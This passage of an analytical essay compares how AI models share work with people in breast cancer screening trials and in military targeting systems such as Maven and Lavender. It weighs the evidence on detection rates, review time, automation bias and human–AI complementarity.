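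This matters because some of the additional cancers may be overdiagnosed, meaning they would never have harmed the woman. Finding such a tumour raises sensitivity as much as finding a deadly one. According to Hernström and colleagues, 53 of the 76 additional cancers were invasive, mainly small tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes. The other 23 were in situ, meaning they had not yet grown into the surrounding tissue, and about half of those were high-grade. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, takes the small invasive tumours as a sign of real benefit rather than overdiagnosis. That is plausible, but a harmless tumour would also tend to be small and not to have spread.

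The interval cancers give some support to the optimistic reading. The AI group had fewer that were invasive (75 against 89), fewer that were larger than 2 cm or otherwise advanced (38 against 48), and fewer that were not luminal A, a slow-growing type (43 against 59). Gommers and colleagues report these figures only descriptively. If the pattern is real, some of the additional cancers found at screening were dangerous ones that radiologists caught in time.

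MASAI also tested a whole workflow, in which most scans had one reader instead of two and radiologists could see the AI's scores and its marks on suspicious areas. The trial can't separate the effects of these changes. Having only one reader may have lost a few cancers while the marks helped radiologists find many more, or the marks may have done little and a score of 10 may have made radiologists look harder. To find out, researchers would need more groups, such as one with triage but no marks and one with marks but no triage. A programme that copied only the triage could reasonably expect less reading, but not necessarily 29% more cancers detected.

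### Software as the second reader

A programme can also keep two readings of every scan and have software do one of them. The radiologist reads without seeing the model's result, and the usual procedure settles disagreements. The benefit depends on whether the radiologist and the model make different mistakes, since a cancer that both miss goes undetected. A second radiologist might also have noticed information that the model isn't given, such as a note about a lump the woman has felt.

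The Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study tested this arrangement while keeping both radiologists. Two radiologists and an AI model read every scan independently, and any scan that at least one of them flagged went to a consensus discussion. Since every woman had all three readings, the researchers could work out afterwards what any combination of readers would have found. *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence*, a review, gives 261 cancers for one radiologist plus AI and 250 for two radiologists. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, report that one radiologist plus AI in ScreenTrustCAD found 4% more cancers (95% confidence interval 0% to 9%) than two radiologists, with 4% fewer recalls.

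The design has an advantage over MASAI's because it compares readings of the same women, so chance differences between two groups cannot affect the result. Its weakness is that every radiologist in the study knew another radiologist would also read the scan. Radiologists might read more or less carefully if software were their only backup, which the study did not test.

The consensus discussion also complicates the result. In a later analysis, *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues found that recalled women more often had cancer if the model had flagged their scan than if a radiologist had. The model's flags may have been more accurate. But the same pattern would appear if the people in the discussion required more evidence to recall a woman flagged by the model than one flagged by a radiologist, in which case they may have dismissed some cancers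 the model had found. Replacing the second reader with software creates this new way to miss a cancer, because the software cannot argue for recall in the discussion when it alone has detected the cancer.

British data are broadly consistent with the Swedish results. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* evaluates Google's mammography model on 115,973 mammograms from five services of the National Health Service (NHS), with 39 months of follow-up. The model flagged 54.1% of the cancers and the first human reader 43.7%, but the model's specificity was slightly lower (94.3% against 95.2%). These sensitivities are far below those in MASAI, probably because the long follow-up counts many cancers that were not yet visible at screening. In a simulation, replacing the second reader with the model increased detection by 17.7% and reduced reading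 time by 32%. Replacing one of the two readers saved less than half the reading time, probably because a person and a model often disagree and people have to settle the disagreements.

The researchers then ran the model at 12 sites on 9,266 current cases, without letting it affect anyone's care. Before the model could harm a patient, they found that the new data differed enough from the old to require recalibrating the threshold. The army that moves its system to another road faces the same problem.

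In the Netherlands, a group led by the radiologist Ritse Mann also found more cancers with one reader plus AI than with two readers, regardless of breast density, Allegretto reports in *AI shows promise as second reader in breast cancer screening*.

### The British trial

A much larger trial, EDITH (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health), is now comparing both triage and replacement with ordinary double reading. It plans to include 660,000 women at about 30 British centres. According to its entry in the public trial registry ISRCTN, *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer in the UK breast screening programme* (2025), the trial randomises clinic days rather than individual women, so everyone who attends a centre on the same day gets the same arrangement.

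On some days two experts read each scan as usual. On others, one expert reads it and the AI then checks for cancers she may have missed. On the remaining days the AI reads the scan first. One expert then reads it if the AI gives a low likelihood of cancer, and two read it if the likelihood is high. They can see the AI's result in both cases. A scan with a very high likelihood always goes to arbitration, where a third expert or a panel decides. Unlike simple triage, this rule prevents a radiologist from dismissing the AI's strongest warnings on her own.

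The researchers will count an arrangement as a meaningful improvement if it finds at least one more cancer per 1,000 women, roughly the difference found in MASAI. They will accept up to two extra recalls per 1,000. Each centre uses one AI tool, assigned at random from an approved set, and a side study will compare the tools on the same mammograms. MASAI tested only one tool in one region.

EDITH's first results will not resolve the doubt about interval cancers, because the main analysis comes before the researchers can count them. They plan to do so over the three years after screening. With around 220,000 women in each group, about four times as many as in MASAI, the margin of error on that count should be roughly half as wide as MASAI's. That might be enough to tell whether a fall of about 12% is real.

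The registry entry gave May 2026 as the planned start. NHS England announced in *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* that recruitment had begun in Cambridge. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* dates the announcement to 23 November 2026. The researchers plan to enrol women until November 2028.

### A second look at normal readings

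With a safety net, the radiologist assesses the scan before seeing any output from the model. If she judges it normal and the model rates it as highly suspicious, she gets an alert with the location of the suspicious area, and she either changes her assessment or rejects the alert. This limits automation bias because she has already formed a view, though she may still accept a wrong alert.

Eisemann and colleagues tested a safety net in PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites from July 2021 to February 2023. Their system also tagged the least suspicious scans, 56.7% of the total, as normal in the worklist, and the radiologist could see this before she opened the scan. Her first opinion was therefore not completely independent, even for untagged scans, because she could infer that the system had not rated them among the least suspicious.

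Radiologists used the system for 260,739 of the women. The model rated 3,959 of these scans as highly suspicious, and the radiologists got an alert for the 2,233 that they had read as normal. They accepted 1,077 alerts, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. About 38% of these recalls found cancer, compared with about 15% of all recalls in the study. Eisemann and colleagues say that the 204 cancers would have been missed without the alerts. This may be slightly too strong, since a second radiologist also read each scan and could have flagged some of the cancers on her own.

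The radiologists rejected the other 1,156 alerts, and only follow-up will show how many of those women had cancer. If a radiologist wrongly rejects an alert, the cancer is missed unless the other radiologist flags the scan. The safety net also misses a cancer if both radiologists judge the scan normal and the model rates it only moderately suspicious, because that rating triggers no alert. It never prompts a radiologist to reconsider a scan she found suspicious, so it can't correct her false alarms.

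After adjustment, the AI group had 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women and the comparison group 5.7, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Recall was about the same, at 37.4 and 38.3 per 1,000. Before adjustment, the rates per 1,000 were 6.4 and 6.0 for cancers and 44.5 and 38.4 for recalls. Adjustment therefore more than doubled the difference in cancers and reversed the difference in recalls.

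Radiologists chose for each scan whether to use the AI viewer. Some read all the scans tagged as normal in that viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because the AI viewer at first couldn't enlarge all four images together. As a result, the comparison group, which consisted of scans read without the AI viewer, had more than its share of difficult scans. Eisemann and colleagues discovered this while the study was running and changed their analysis. They gave the most weight to scans that were about equally likely to end up in either group, based on who read them and whether they were tagged as normal.

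This is a reasonable correction, and several other methods gave similar results. But it can only account for what the researchers recorded. If a radiologist switched viewers because something in an image bothered her, no record would show it. Some of the authors also work for Vara, which sells the system. MASAI is therefore better evidence on whether AI support increases detection, although PRAIM included more than four times as many women, along with 119 radiologists and five makes of X-ray equipment.

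The two studies also differ in the kinds of additional cancers they found. PRAIM, the German study, found about one additional cancer per 1,000 women, and about 60% of these were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form confined to the milk ducts that may never become invasive. In MASAI, less than a third of the additional cancers were in situ, so overdiagnosis is a more serious worry in PRAIM.

### Scans that no radiologist opens

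In every arrangement so far, at least one person looks at each scan. A programme could instead let the model clear the lowest-scoring scans on its own. No radiologist would see those scans, so nobody would be left to catch a cancer that the model missed.

Some radiologists think that AI is ready to take over readings. After ScreenTrustCAD, in which AI alone performed about as well as two radiologists, its senior author Fredrik Strand told AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, that AI could now "assist and replace radiologist reads". The review *Deep Learning in Breast Cancer Imaging* describes a division of labour that part of the same group proposed in 2020. No radiologist would read the mammograms of women with low AI scores, and women with very high scores would get extra tests, such as an MRI scan, even if two radiologists had cleared them. From data on 547 women with cancer and 6,817 without,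 the researchers concluded that this could halve radiologists' workload, and that the model could clear many women without missing any cancer that radiologists would have found.

Other estimates include some missed cancers. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a Norwegian study of 30,724 three-dimensional mammography examinations. Triage by AI score could have cut human reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found. A cut of more than 50% is possible only if some scans get no human reader.

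Eisemann and colleagues used the PRAIM data to calculate what would have happened if nobody had read the scans tagged as normal. The number of readings would have fallen by 56.7%, recalls would have been 15.0% lower than with double reading, and the AI group would still have found 16.7% more cancers than the comparison group. Reading time in the AI group would have fallen by less, about 46%, because radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on a scan tagged as normal and 67 seconds on any other.

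Across both groups, radiologists found only 45 cancers among the 262,055 scans tagged as normal, which strengthens the case for leaving such scans unread. If two people read each scan and the average times apply throughout, that is roughly 126 hours of reading per cancer, compared with under three hours for the remaining scans. The tagged scans also led to 3,067 recalls, or about 67 needless ones for every cancer found. By the threshold formula, a programme that considers a missed cancer 50 times as bad as a needless recall would do better not to make these recalls, even ignoring the effort of reading the scans, while one that considers it 100 times as bad would do better to make them.

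The shortage of radiologists gives the argument some urgency. In LBC's *NHS invites first women to breast cancer screening using AI*, Stephen Harden, president of the Royal College of Radiologists, says that more than a fifth of British breast radiologists are due to retire by 2030. In NDTV's *Can AI Detect Breast Cancer Earlier?*, Fiona Gilbert, a leader of EDITH, points out that fewer than one in 100 screened women has cancer, and that reading the many normal images more efficiently would give specialists more time for patients. Neither concludes that scans should go unread. Harden describes AI as a second pair of eyes and warns that it will not quickly solve the shortage.

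One argument against AI-only reading is that radiologists found cancers in 45 women whose scans the model had tagged as normal. Careful readers might have found more, because half of the readings of tagged scans in the AI group took 16 seconds or less. Radiologists in that group found 20 cancers among 154,891 tagged scans, while those in the comparison group found 25 among only 107,164. The difference could be due to chance or to the way radiologists sorted their work, but it is also what one would expect if the tag made them less attentive. The count excludes cancers that both the model and the radiologists missed. Leaving tagged scans unread would not make those cases worse, but it would remove any chance of radiologists catching more of them.

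Another objection is that a model's errors can affect many women at once. When a tired radiologist misses cancers in one batch, her colleague may catch them. But if new X-ray equipment or a software update shifts a model's scores, the model can start missing the same kind of cancer at every clinic that uses it. The need to recalibrate Google's model shows that such shifts happen, and Vara updated its models three times during PRAIM. If a human read every scan, someone might notice that suspicious images were getting low scores.

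A programme could try to keep that protection by having radiologists read a random sample of the low-scoring scans. This could reveal gross failures, but smaller ones would be harder to detect. At PRAIM's rate, 10,000 such scans would contain about two cancers that radiologists could find. If the model began missing twice as many, they would contain about four, and that increase would be hard to distinguish from chance. The programme would discover such failures mainly through interval cancers, years later.

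Although their simulation was favourable, Eisemann and colleagues want guidelines to define where software may replace human double reading, after the risks, benefits and legal position have been assessed. For the duration of the EDITH trial, the NHS has decided that "every scan will still be seen by a specialist", as its clinical director for cancer, Peter Johnson, promised the women invited to take part.

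The disagreement is partly about how the saved time would be used. If radiologists spent those 126 hours on scans with high scores, on rejected alerts or on shortening the wait for a biopsy, they would very probably help more women than by looking for one more cancer among the scans tagged as normal. If the health service employed fewer radiologists instead, it would save money while women bore the additional risk. Less practice with normal scans might also affect radiologists' skill. The accuracy figures don't show which option a health service would choose.

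## How AI divides the work of identifying targets

Targeting software makes a chain of estimates from many kinds of data, with different people checking different ones, whereas a mammography model makes one kind of estimate from one set of images. The best-documented example is the Maven Smart System, the US military's main targeting software, but there is little public evidence about it. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, says it is hard to understand how the journalist Katrina Manson obtained so much information for *Project Maven*, her 2026 book about the system. Other writers rely heavily on her reporting, so several articles that give the same figure may have only one source.

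### One nomination from sensor to approval

Suppose a drone films a truck under a net beside a warehouse, and the truck may be a missile launcher. The table follows the truck through a system like Maven. Most of the second column draws on *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), and on Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024). The other columns show a typical division of work in a headquarters. In a hurried attack, one person may do several of these jobs, and the order can change.

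| Step | What the software supplies | Who checks it | Against what |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensor feeds | The drone's video and other data on one map | Sensor operator | Time, position and quality of the recording |
| Detection and classification | A box around the truck and the label "launcher" | Image analyst | The video, older images, other sensors |
| Fusion | Links to intercepted calls, radar and reports | Intelligence analyst | The original records and their origins |
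| Ranking | The truck's place on a list | Targeting staff | The commander's priorities |
| Weapon pairing | A ranked list of aircraft or missiles | Operations staff | What is available and what damage it would do |
| Analyst review | The assembled file | Senior analyst | Gaps, contradictions and newer evidence |
| Legal advice | No-strike zones, estimates of civilian harm | Military lawyer | The law of war and the rules of engagement |
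| Approval | The file and the options | Commander | The staff's advice and the aims of the operation |

The image analyst's job is the closest to a radiologist's. She can compare the model's label with the picture and reject it if the supposed launcher is a truck carrying pipes. She is much less likely to notice a launcher that the model has missed. As CSIS explains, the military had too few analysts to watch all the video from its cameras, and some footage went unreviewed. The software lets analysts concentrate on the places it flags, so there may be nobody checking the rest.

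Public claims about Maven's detection accuracy conflict. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) quotes the head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which supplied Maven's image-recognition models, as claiming that these models match or exceed human performance. In the same year, Manson reported for Bloomberg that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, while soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps did so 84% of the time. The two claims may concern different models and tasks. Neither includes a false-alarm rate, and both are too old to describe the current software.

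Fusion is harder to check than detection because the analyst has to know where each record came from to tell whether the records are independent. Suppose one in ten trucks of this kind is a launcher, and that a radar signal, an intercepted call and an informant's report are each five times as likely to point to a launcher as to an ordinary truck. If the three are independent, the odds that the truck is a launcher rise from 1:9 to 125:9, a probability of 93%. But the caller may have been repeating the informant's rumour, and the analyst may have interpreted the radar signal with that rumour in mind. The three records would then amount to one piece of evidence, and the probability would be only 36%.

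Language models add to this difficulty. The former chief technology officer for Maven at the NGA told Manson that these models can process thousands of detections, find patterns over time and help analysts interpret what an enemy intends. An analyst can quickly compare a box with a picture, but to check a summary of thousands of detections she has to go back to the detections, which is the work the summary was supposed to save her.

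Pairing a weapon with a target takes judgement as well as technical comparison. In the Pentagon's demonstrations, the user compares weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel, among other things. A weapon that does best on all three could still bring down the houses behind the warehouse. CSIS writes that Maven can show civilians' locations on the same screen, but someone has to decide how much their presence matters compared with a faster strike.

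The lawyer depends on what others have entered into Maven. According to Nadibaidze and colleagues, its display puts potential targets in yellow boxes and no-strike zones in blue ones. If the warehouse has no blue box, the lawyer cannot tell from the screen whether it is an ordinary warehouse or whether families are sheltering inside and nobody has recorded it.

By the time the commander sees the truck, other people and programs have selected the evidence, labeled the truck, ranked it on the target list and chosen the weapon. She can't repeat their work, but she can ask how old the video is, who confirmed the label and whether anyone has looked inside the warehouse. Her approval means little if nobody can answer these questions.

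### From drone video to the war with Iran

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to help analysts search drone video. It had more than 4 million hours of this video by 2019. Thousands of people labelled and organised the first training data. By the end of 2017, intelligence units were using the software in the fight against the Islamic State in Iraq and Syria. Google worked on the project but declined to renew its contract after more than 3,000 employees signed a letter of protest in 2018. Palantir, a data-analysis company, later became the main contractor.

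The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps then helped turn this aid for analysts into a system for organising attacks, through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Troops found practice targets, passed them through the approval process and eventually fired live rounds at them. Developers worked in 90-day cycles, each with a new version, an exercise and a round of complaints. Soldiers told Probasco that they once noticed the algorithm performing worse as the weather changed and worked with the developers to improve it. The software depended on soldiers noticing when it got worse, which is easier in an exercise than in a war because the organisers know where the practice targets are.

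An official of US Central Command told Bloomberg that the military relied on Maven for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria in February 2024. She stressed that the software found potential targets and that people double-checked its recommendations. Later that year Palantir announced that it would bring Claude, Anthropic's language model, to classified networks. Maven had more than 20,000 users by May 2025. CSIS estimates that it had roughly 80,000 a year later, extrapolating from Palantir's claim that the number of users doubles every six months.

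The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, in an operation that the US calls Epic Fury. On 11 March Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in a video that AI tools could do in seconds work that had taken hours or even days. He promised that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", DefenseScoop reported. Cooper did not name the tools. Manson said in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, an interview with Hendrix (2026), that her reporting identified them as Maven with both image recognition and Claude. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war, according to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026).

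The war also showed how much the system depended on a single supplier. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon put Claude to "any lawful use", because it wanted to keep restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic challenged the label in court. President Trump gave federal agencies six months to stop using Claude. An under-secretary of defence admitted that he could not simply switch to another model, because preparing one for classified systems takes a lot of work.

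### Twenty people instead of two thousand

The best-known claim about Maven's efficiency comes from Probasco. She writes that the 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven and about 20 people, matched the performance of the US targeting cell for urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 staff. Her study draws on interviews with soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and on a visit to one development exercise.

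This is weak evidence of how well a small cell would do in a war. The 20 people worked in exercises, without an enemy trying to deceive them, and many of those interviewed had helped to build or use the system. Probasco deliberately leaves out operational details, so readers can't tell whether "performance" means speed, number of targets or accuracy. The two staff counts also may not cover the same jobs.

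The claim changed as others repeated it. CSET, the Georgetown University centre that published Probasco's study, later summarised the claim as a team of 20 doing what had "required" 2,000. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin's *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) calls it a hundredfold cut in the time needed to target accurately, but its figures show a hundredfold cut in staff.

A large saving is plausible because much of the old work had little to do with judging targets. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who led Project Maven at the start, said his people used to spend about 97% of their time assembling data and 3% analysing it. Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told Congress that analysts swivelled between eight disconnected screens.

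If Cukor's rough figure held for the cell of 2003, software that did all the gathering would let each person handle 33 times as many targets (100 ÷ 3) and still spend as long as before analysing each one. With a hundredfold saving, each person would have only a third of the old analysis time per target, unless the software did the rest of the analysis or the old staff had been doing other things. Automating the gathering takes nothing away from human judgement, but the further saving might.

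Software can also speed up an attack without predicting anything. With Kropyva, an application that volunteers wrote for Ukraine's artillery, a soldier enters the coordinates of a target that a person has already identified on a tablet, and the application sends them to the nearest battery. Nadibaidze and colleagues note that it's uncertain whether some of the Ukrainian systems contain any AI, so faster strikes alone don't show that machines have become better at recognising targets.

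### 1,000 or 5,000 targets a day

Manson's book also claims that Maven's capacity rose from about 1,000 to 5,000 targets a day when language models were added to image recognition. CSIS traces this claim to one anonymous NGA official. Later accounts differ on what the 5,000 refers to. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) says the system "process[es]" 5,000 targets a day, whereas Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site that summarised an extract from the book, says American forces hit that many.

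The official strike counts from Iran fit only the first version. *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, a Washington Institute analysis by US Air Force officer Patricia Brennan, reports that US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days. That averages about 340 a day, less than a tenth of the claimed capacity. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that the total reached 13,000 after one month, which would still be only about 430 a day.

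The first day is also poor evidence of how fast Maven can find targets. CSIS calls 1,000 strikes in 24 hours a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. But staff can prepare targets such as airfields long before a war, and the number of strikes also depends on how many aircraft and missiles are within range. Manson said the first-day total "doesn't have to be because of AI".

### Minutes per nomination

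If reviewers share the nominations equally, the time for each one is

reviewers × hours worked × 60 ÷ nominations.

If 20 reviewers split 5,000 nominations a day and each worked a 12-hour shift without breaks, they would have an average of 2 minutes and 53 seconds for each nomination. The reviewer count and the nomination count come from different accounts. The 20 people took part in exercises in 2023 and 2024 and did more than review nominations, while the 5,000 is an anonymous official's figure for a later version of the system. No public source reports that 20 people have ever reviewed 5,000 nominations in a day.

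| Nominations a day | Basis for the number | Time for each with 20 reviewers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 340 | Average daily strikes on Iran over 38 days | 42 minutes |
| 1,000 | Strikes on the first day | 14 minutes |
| 5,000 | Claimed capacity with language models | Just under 3 minutes |

The first two rows overstate the time available for each review, because they count only strikes, and reviewers also spend time on nominations they reject. But the military surely had more than 20 reviewers for a war of this size. The arithmetic shows only how quickly the time shrinks if output grows and the number of reviewers stays the same.

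One of the Army's goals would leave even less time for each decision. Probasco writes that Army leaders hoped Maven would help units make 1,000 high-quality decisions in an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. She does not say how many people would make them. If 20 people divided them equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

A short review can be careful. In the German screening study, radiologists averaged little more than a minute even on scans the software had not tagged as normal. But a radiologist has nearly everything she needs in front of her, has answered the same question thousands of times, and can call the woman back if she is unsure. A reviewer who has three minutes to assess the truck may need half of that time to find out when the informant last saw it.

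Reviewers also wouldn't have to spend the average time on every case. At 5,000 nominations a day, each of the 20 reviewers would get 250. A reviewer could spend one minute on each of 225 easy cases and nearly 20 minutes on each of the other 25. This is triage, as in the Swedish mammography trial, and it has the same weakness. If the software's confidence decides which cases count as easy, reviewers will spend only one minute on each mistake it makes with high confidence.

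### Gospel and Lavender

Israel's military calls its May 2021 operation in Gaza the first AI war. By then it had built a platform combining its data on armed groups there. Two Israeli systems became widely known after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. Gospel reportedly recommends buildings as targets, and Lavender reportedly marks people. A third system, Where's Daddy?, reportedly uses phone locations to alert operators when a person already on the target list arrives at a particular place.

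Skynet, an earlier program of the US National Security Agency, also scored people in this way. It used records from Pakistan's mobile phone network to score how closely people's calls and travel resembled those of couriers for terrorist groups. Nadibaidze and colleagues caution that Skynet was probably only one part of the process of identifying targets.

Most of the claims about Lavender come from an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham, published in April 2024 in +972 Magazine and Local Call and based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They told him that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They said that early in the war the army checked a sample of several hundred names by hand, found about 90% of them correct and approved the use of the lists. One officer said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly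 to check that the target was a man.

As Abraham describes the check, the remaining 10% is the share of marked people who should not have been marked, which would be about 3,700 people on a list of 37,000. Some accounts, including Republic World's *Maven Smart System Explained*, call this 10% a "false positive rate". In the usual sense, that would mean Lavender wrongly marked one in ten of the people who weren't militants. Gaza has roughly half a million adult men, so Lavender would have marked about 50,000 of them by mistake, which is more than the whole list.

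Even the 90% figure depends on what the checkers counted as correct. They presumably compared the names with other intelligence, so it measures agreement with what the army already believed about these men. It doesn't show how many of them were fighters rather than clerks, or how many militants the system missed.

The Israeli military denied the central claims, saying it did not use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts had to examine each target independently and verify that it met the legal definitions. If that is right, Lavender may have organised the evidence without estimating anyone's status. The military has not published records that would let outsiders check this account.

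The 20-second figure is also disputed. Citing later reporting by the journalist Elizabeth Dwoskin, Kahn and colleagues write in a footnote that the early reports of reviews lasting only seconds were "likely incorrect". They say Israel's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders were willing to accept, but they don't examine the controversy further. Their footnote is a reason to treat the figure as unproven, but it doesn't prove that reviews were thorough.

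More reviewers would help if the problem was hurried review, but they would do little if it was a low standard of confidence, because a careful reviewer who applies a low standard will still approve weak cases. An army that sets a 90% threshold, as in the earlier example, treats a wrongful strike as 9 times as bad as a missed combatant. If 90% is instead the average for the whole list, the weakest names on it have a lower probability, so the army is treating a wrongful strike as less than 9 times as bad. Commanders would have made that choice themselves, even if they let software select the names.

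Both accounts could be partly true. Officers may have spent seconds on some targets and hours on others, or commanders may have accepted brief checks because they considered 90% good enough.

### The case for faster targeting

Soldiers have good reasons to want such systems. A mobile launcher can fire and drive away while analysts are still collecting data on it, and a warning about a missile battery is useless to a pilot who has already flown over it. According to the Washington Institute, the head of US Air Force Special Operations Command credits AI with cutting the time threat intelligence takes to reach a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds.

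Software can also flag threats that nobody would otherwise have seen. An executive of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its imagery. No army could hire enough people to look at everything, so even if the software misses some launchers, analysts working without it may miss more.

Faster approval might also protect civilians, because the target file is more likely to still be accurate when the strike happens. If approval takes six hours, a launcher may have left a warehouse by then and a family may have moved in. Blanchard and Bruun report suggestions that software could improve estimates of civilian harm, for example by mapping critical infrastructure. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour or quality of judgement.

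CSIS does not give the evidence needed to support that last claim. A more up-to-date file helps only if the army uses the time saved to strike sooner or check more carefully. If it uses that time to process more nominations, each reviewer has more files and no more time for any of them. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, found no evidence that early AI targeting reduced harm in Somalia.

### When approval becomes routine

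Critics fear that the person who approves a target will stop making a decision. Nadibaidze and colleagues warn that people could become "rubber stamps", and Blanchard and Bruun warn that they could become passive approvers. GZERO Media recounts Manson's example of an Army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the system at first but came round to it. He found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets appeared, and he could see little about why the system had flagged them.

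This is one soldier's experience, and accepting nearly every nomination would be correct if nearly all of them were right. If 2% were wrong, a reviewer who made no mistakes would still accept 245 of 250 files. The danger is that after weeks of correctly accepting files, she stops looking for reasons to refuse, and the five wrong ones start to look like the rest.

Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* reports that US commanders say AI supports the process leading to a strike but does not control it. Global Security Review's *Why the “First AI War” is Still a Human Struggle* (2026) calls it a misunderstanding that humans have dropped out of the loop or that strikes depend on AI recommendations alone. Most of the critics quoted here would not dispute that a person approves the strikes, but they doubt that this person has the time and information to refuse.

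An organisation can also discourage refusal. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that militaries use these systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible, and that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. The nomination office in the earlier example from organisation theory has the same problem, because an analyst who spends an hour on the truck and then rejects it adds nothing to the office's count of nominations.

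Brennan, the Air Force officer, sees the advantages of speed but insists that analysts must know when to question a recommendation. The rate at which reviewers reject nominations doesn't show by itself whether they know when to do this, because a rate of 1% could mean that the software is excellent or that nobody is really checking. An army could tell the difference by adding files it knows to be wrong to the queue during exercises and counting how many its reviewers approve.

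## When a person and a model together do better than either alone

Researchers call it complementarity when a person and a model together do better than either does alone. For this to happen, each must sometimes be right where the other is wrong, and there must be a way to tell which one to follow in a given case.

### How errors overlap

Suppose two readers, either two radiologists or a radiologist and a model, examine the same mammograms independently. Each has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, and their errors are unrelated. If a flag from either reader is enough for recall, a cancer goes undetected only when both miss it, which happens for 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of cancers, so sensitivity rises to 96%. But a healthy woman avoids a false alarm only if both readers pass her scan, so specificity falls to 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%. If recall requires a flag from both readers, sensitivity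 falls to 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% and specificity rises to 1 − 0.05 × 0.05 = 99.75%.

In a screening round of 10,000 women, 60 of them with cancer, the rules would have these results:

| Rule for recall | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cancers missed | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One reader decides | 80% | 95% | 12 | 497 |
| Either reader may flag | 96% | 90.25% | about 2 | 969 |
| Both readers must flag | 64% | 99.75% | about 22 | 25 |

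Whether two readers are better than one depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. If a missed cancer is 100 times as bad as a needless recall, a single reader's errors do as much harm as 1,697 needless recalls, and recalling every patient flagged by either reader reduces this to 1,209. If a miss is only 20 times as bad, recalling only patients flagged by both readers is best, with harm equal to 457 needless recalls, against 737 for one reader. At a ratio of 50, the harm is about the same under all three rules, equal to about 1,100 needless recalls, so a second reader adds almost nothing.

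A second reader adds no sensitivity if both readers always miss the same cancers. Real readers usually fall between that case and fully independent errors, because some cancers are hard for everyone to see. Suppose nobody misses the obvious half of the cancers and each reader misses 40% of the faint half. Each reader has a sensitivity of 80%, but they both miss the same 16% of the faint cancers, or 8% of all cancers. If a flag from either reader counts, their combined sensitivity is 92% rather than the 96% that independent errors would give, even though the readers never see each other's opinion. Radiologists who trained with the same model might share even more errors.

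The more a doctor's and a model's judgments overlap, the less their agreement adds. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and a model each flag 70% of the people who have it and 1% of those who don't. After one flag, the probability of disease is 6.5%. After two independent flags, it is 83.1%, which may be enough to justify treatment that neither flag would justify alone. If the doctor and the model always flagged the same people, the probability after both flags would still be 6.5%.

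### What 106 experiments found

In most workplaces, a person sees the model's output and decides what to make of it, with no fixed rule for combining the two opinions. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, each of which measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They compared the combination with whichever did better alone, and expressed each difference in standard deviations (Hedges' g) so that different tasks could be compared.

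On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). A trial such as MASAI, which compared radiologists with and without AI but had no group in which AI read the scans alone, can show that AI helps radiologists but not that the two together do better than AI alone.

The loss was slightly larger for decision tasks, in which people choose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27). Reading a scan and reviewing a target nomination are both decision tasks. For tasks such as writing or making images, there was an estimated gain (g = 0.19) that could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

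Who was better alone mattered much more. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). Where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments that used the same design and an equally accurate AI for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
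| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

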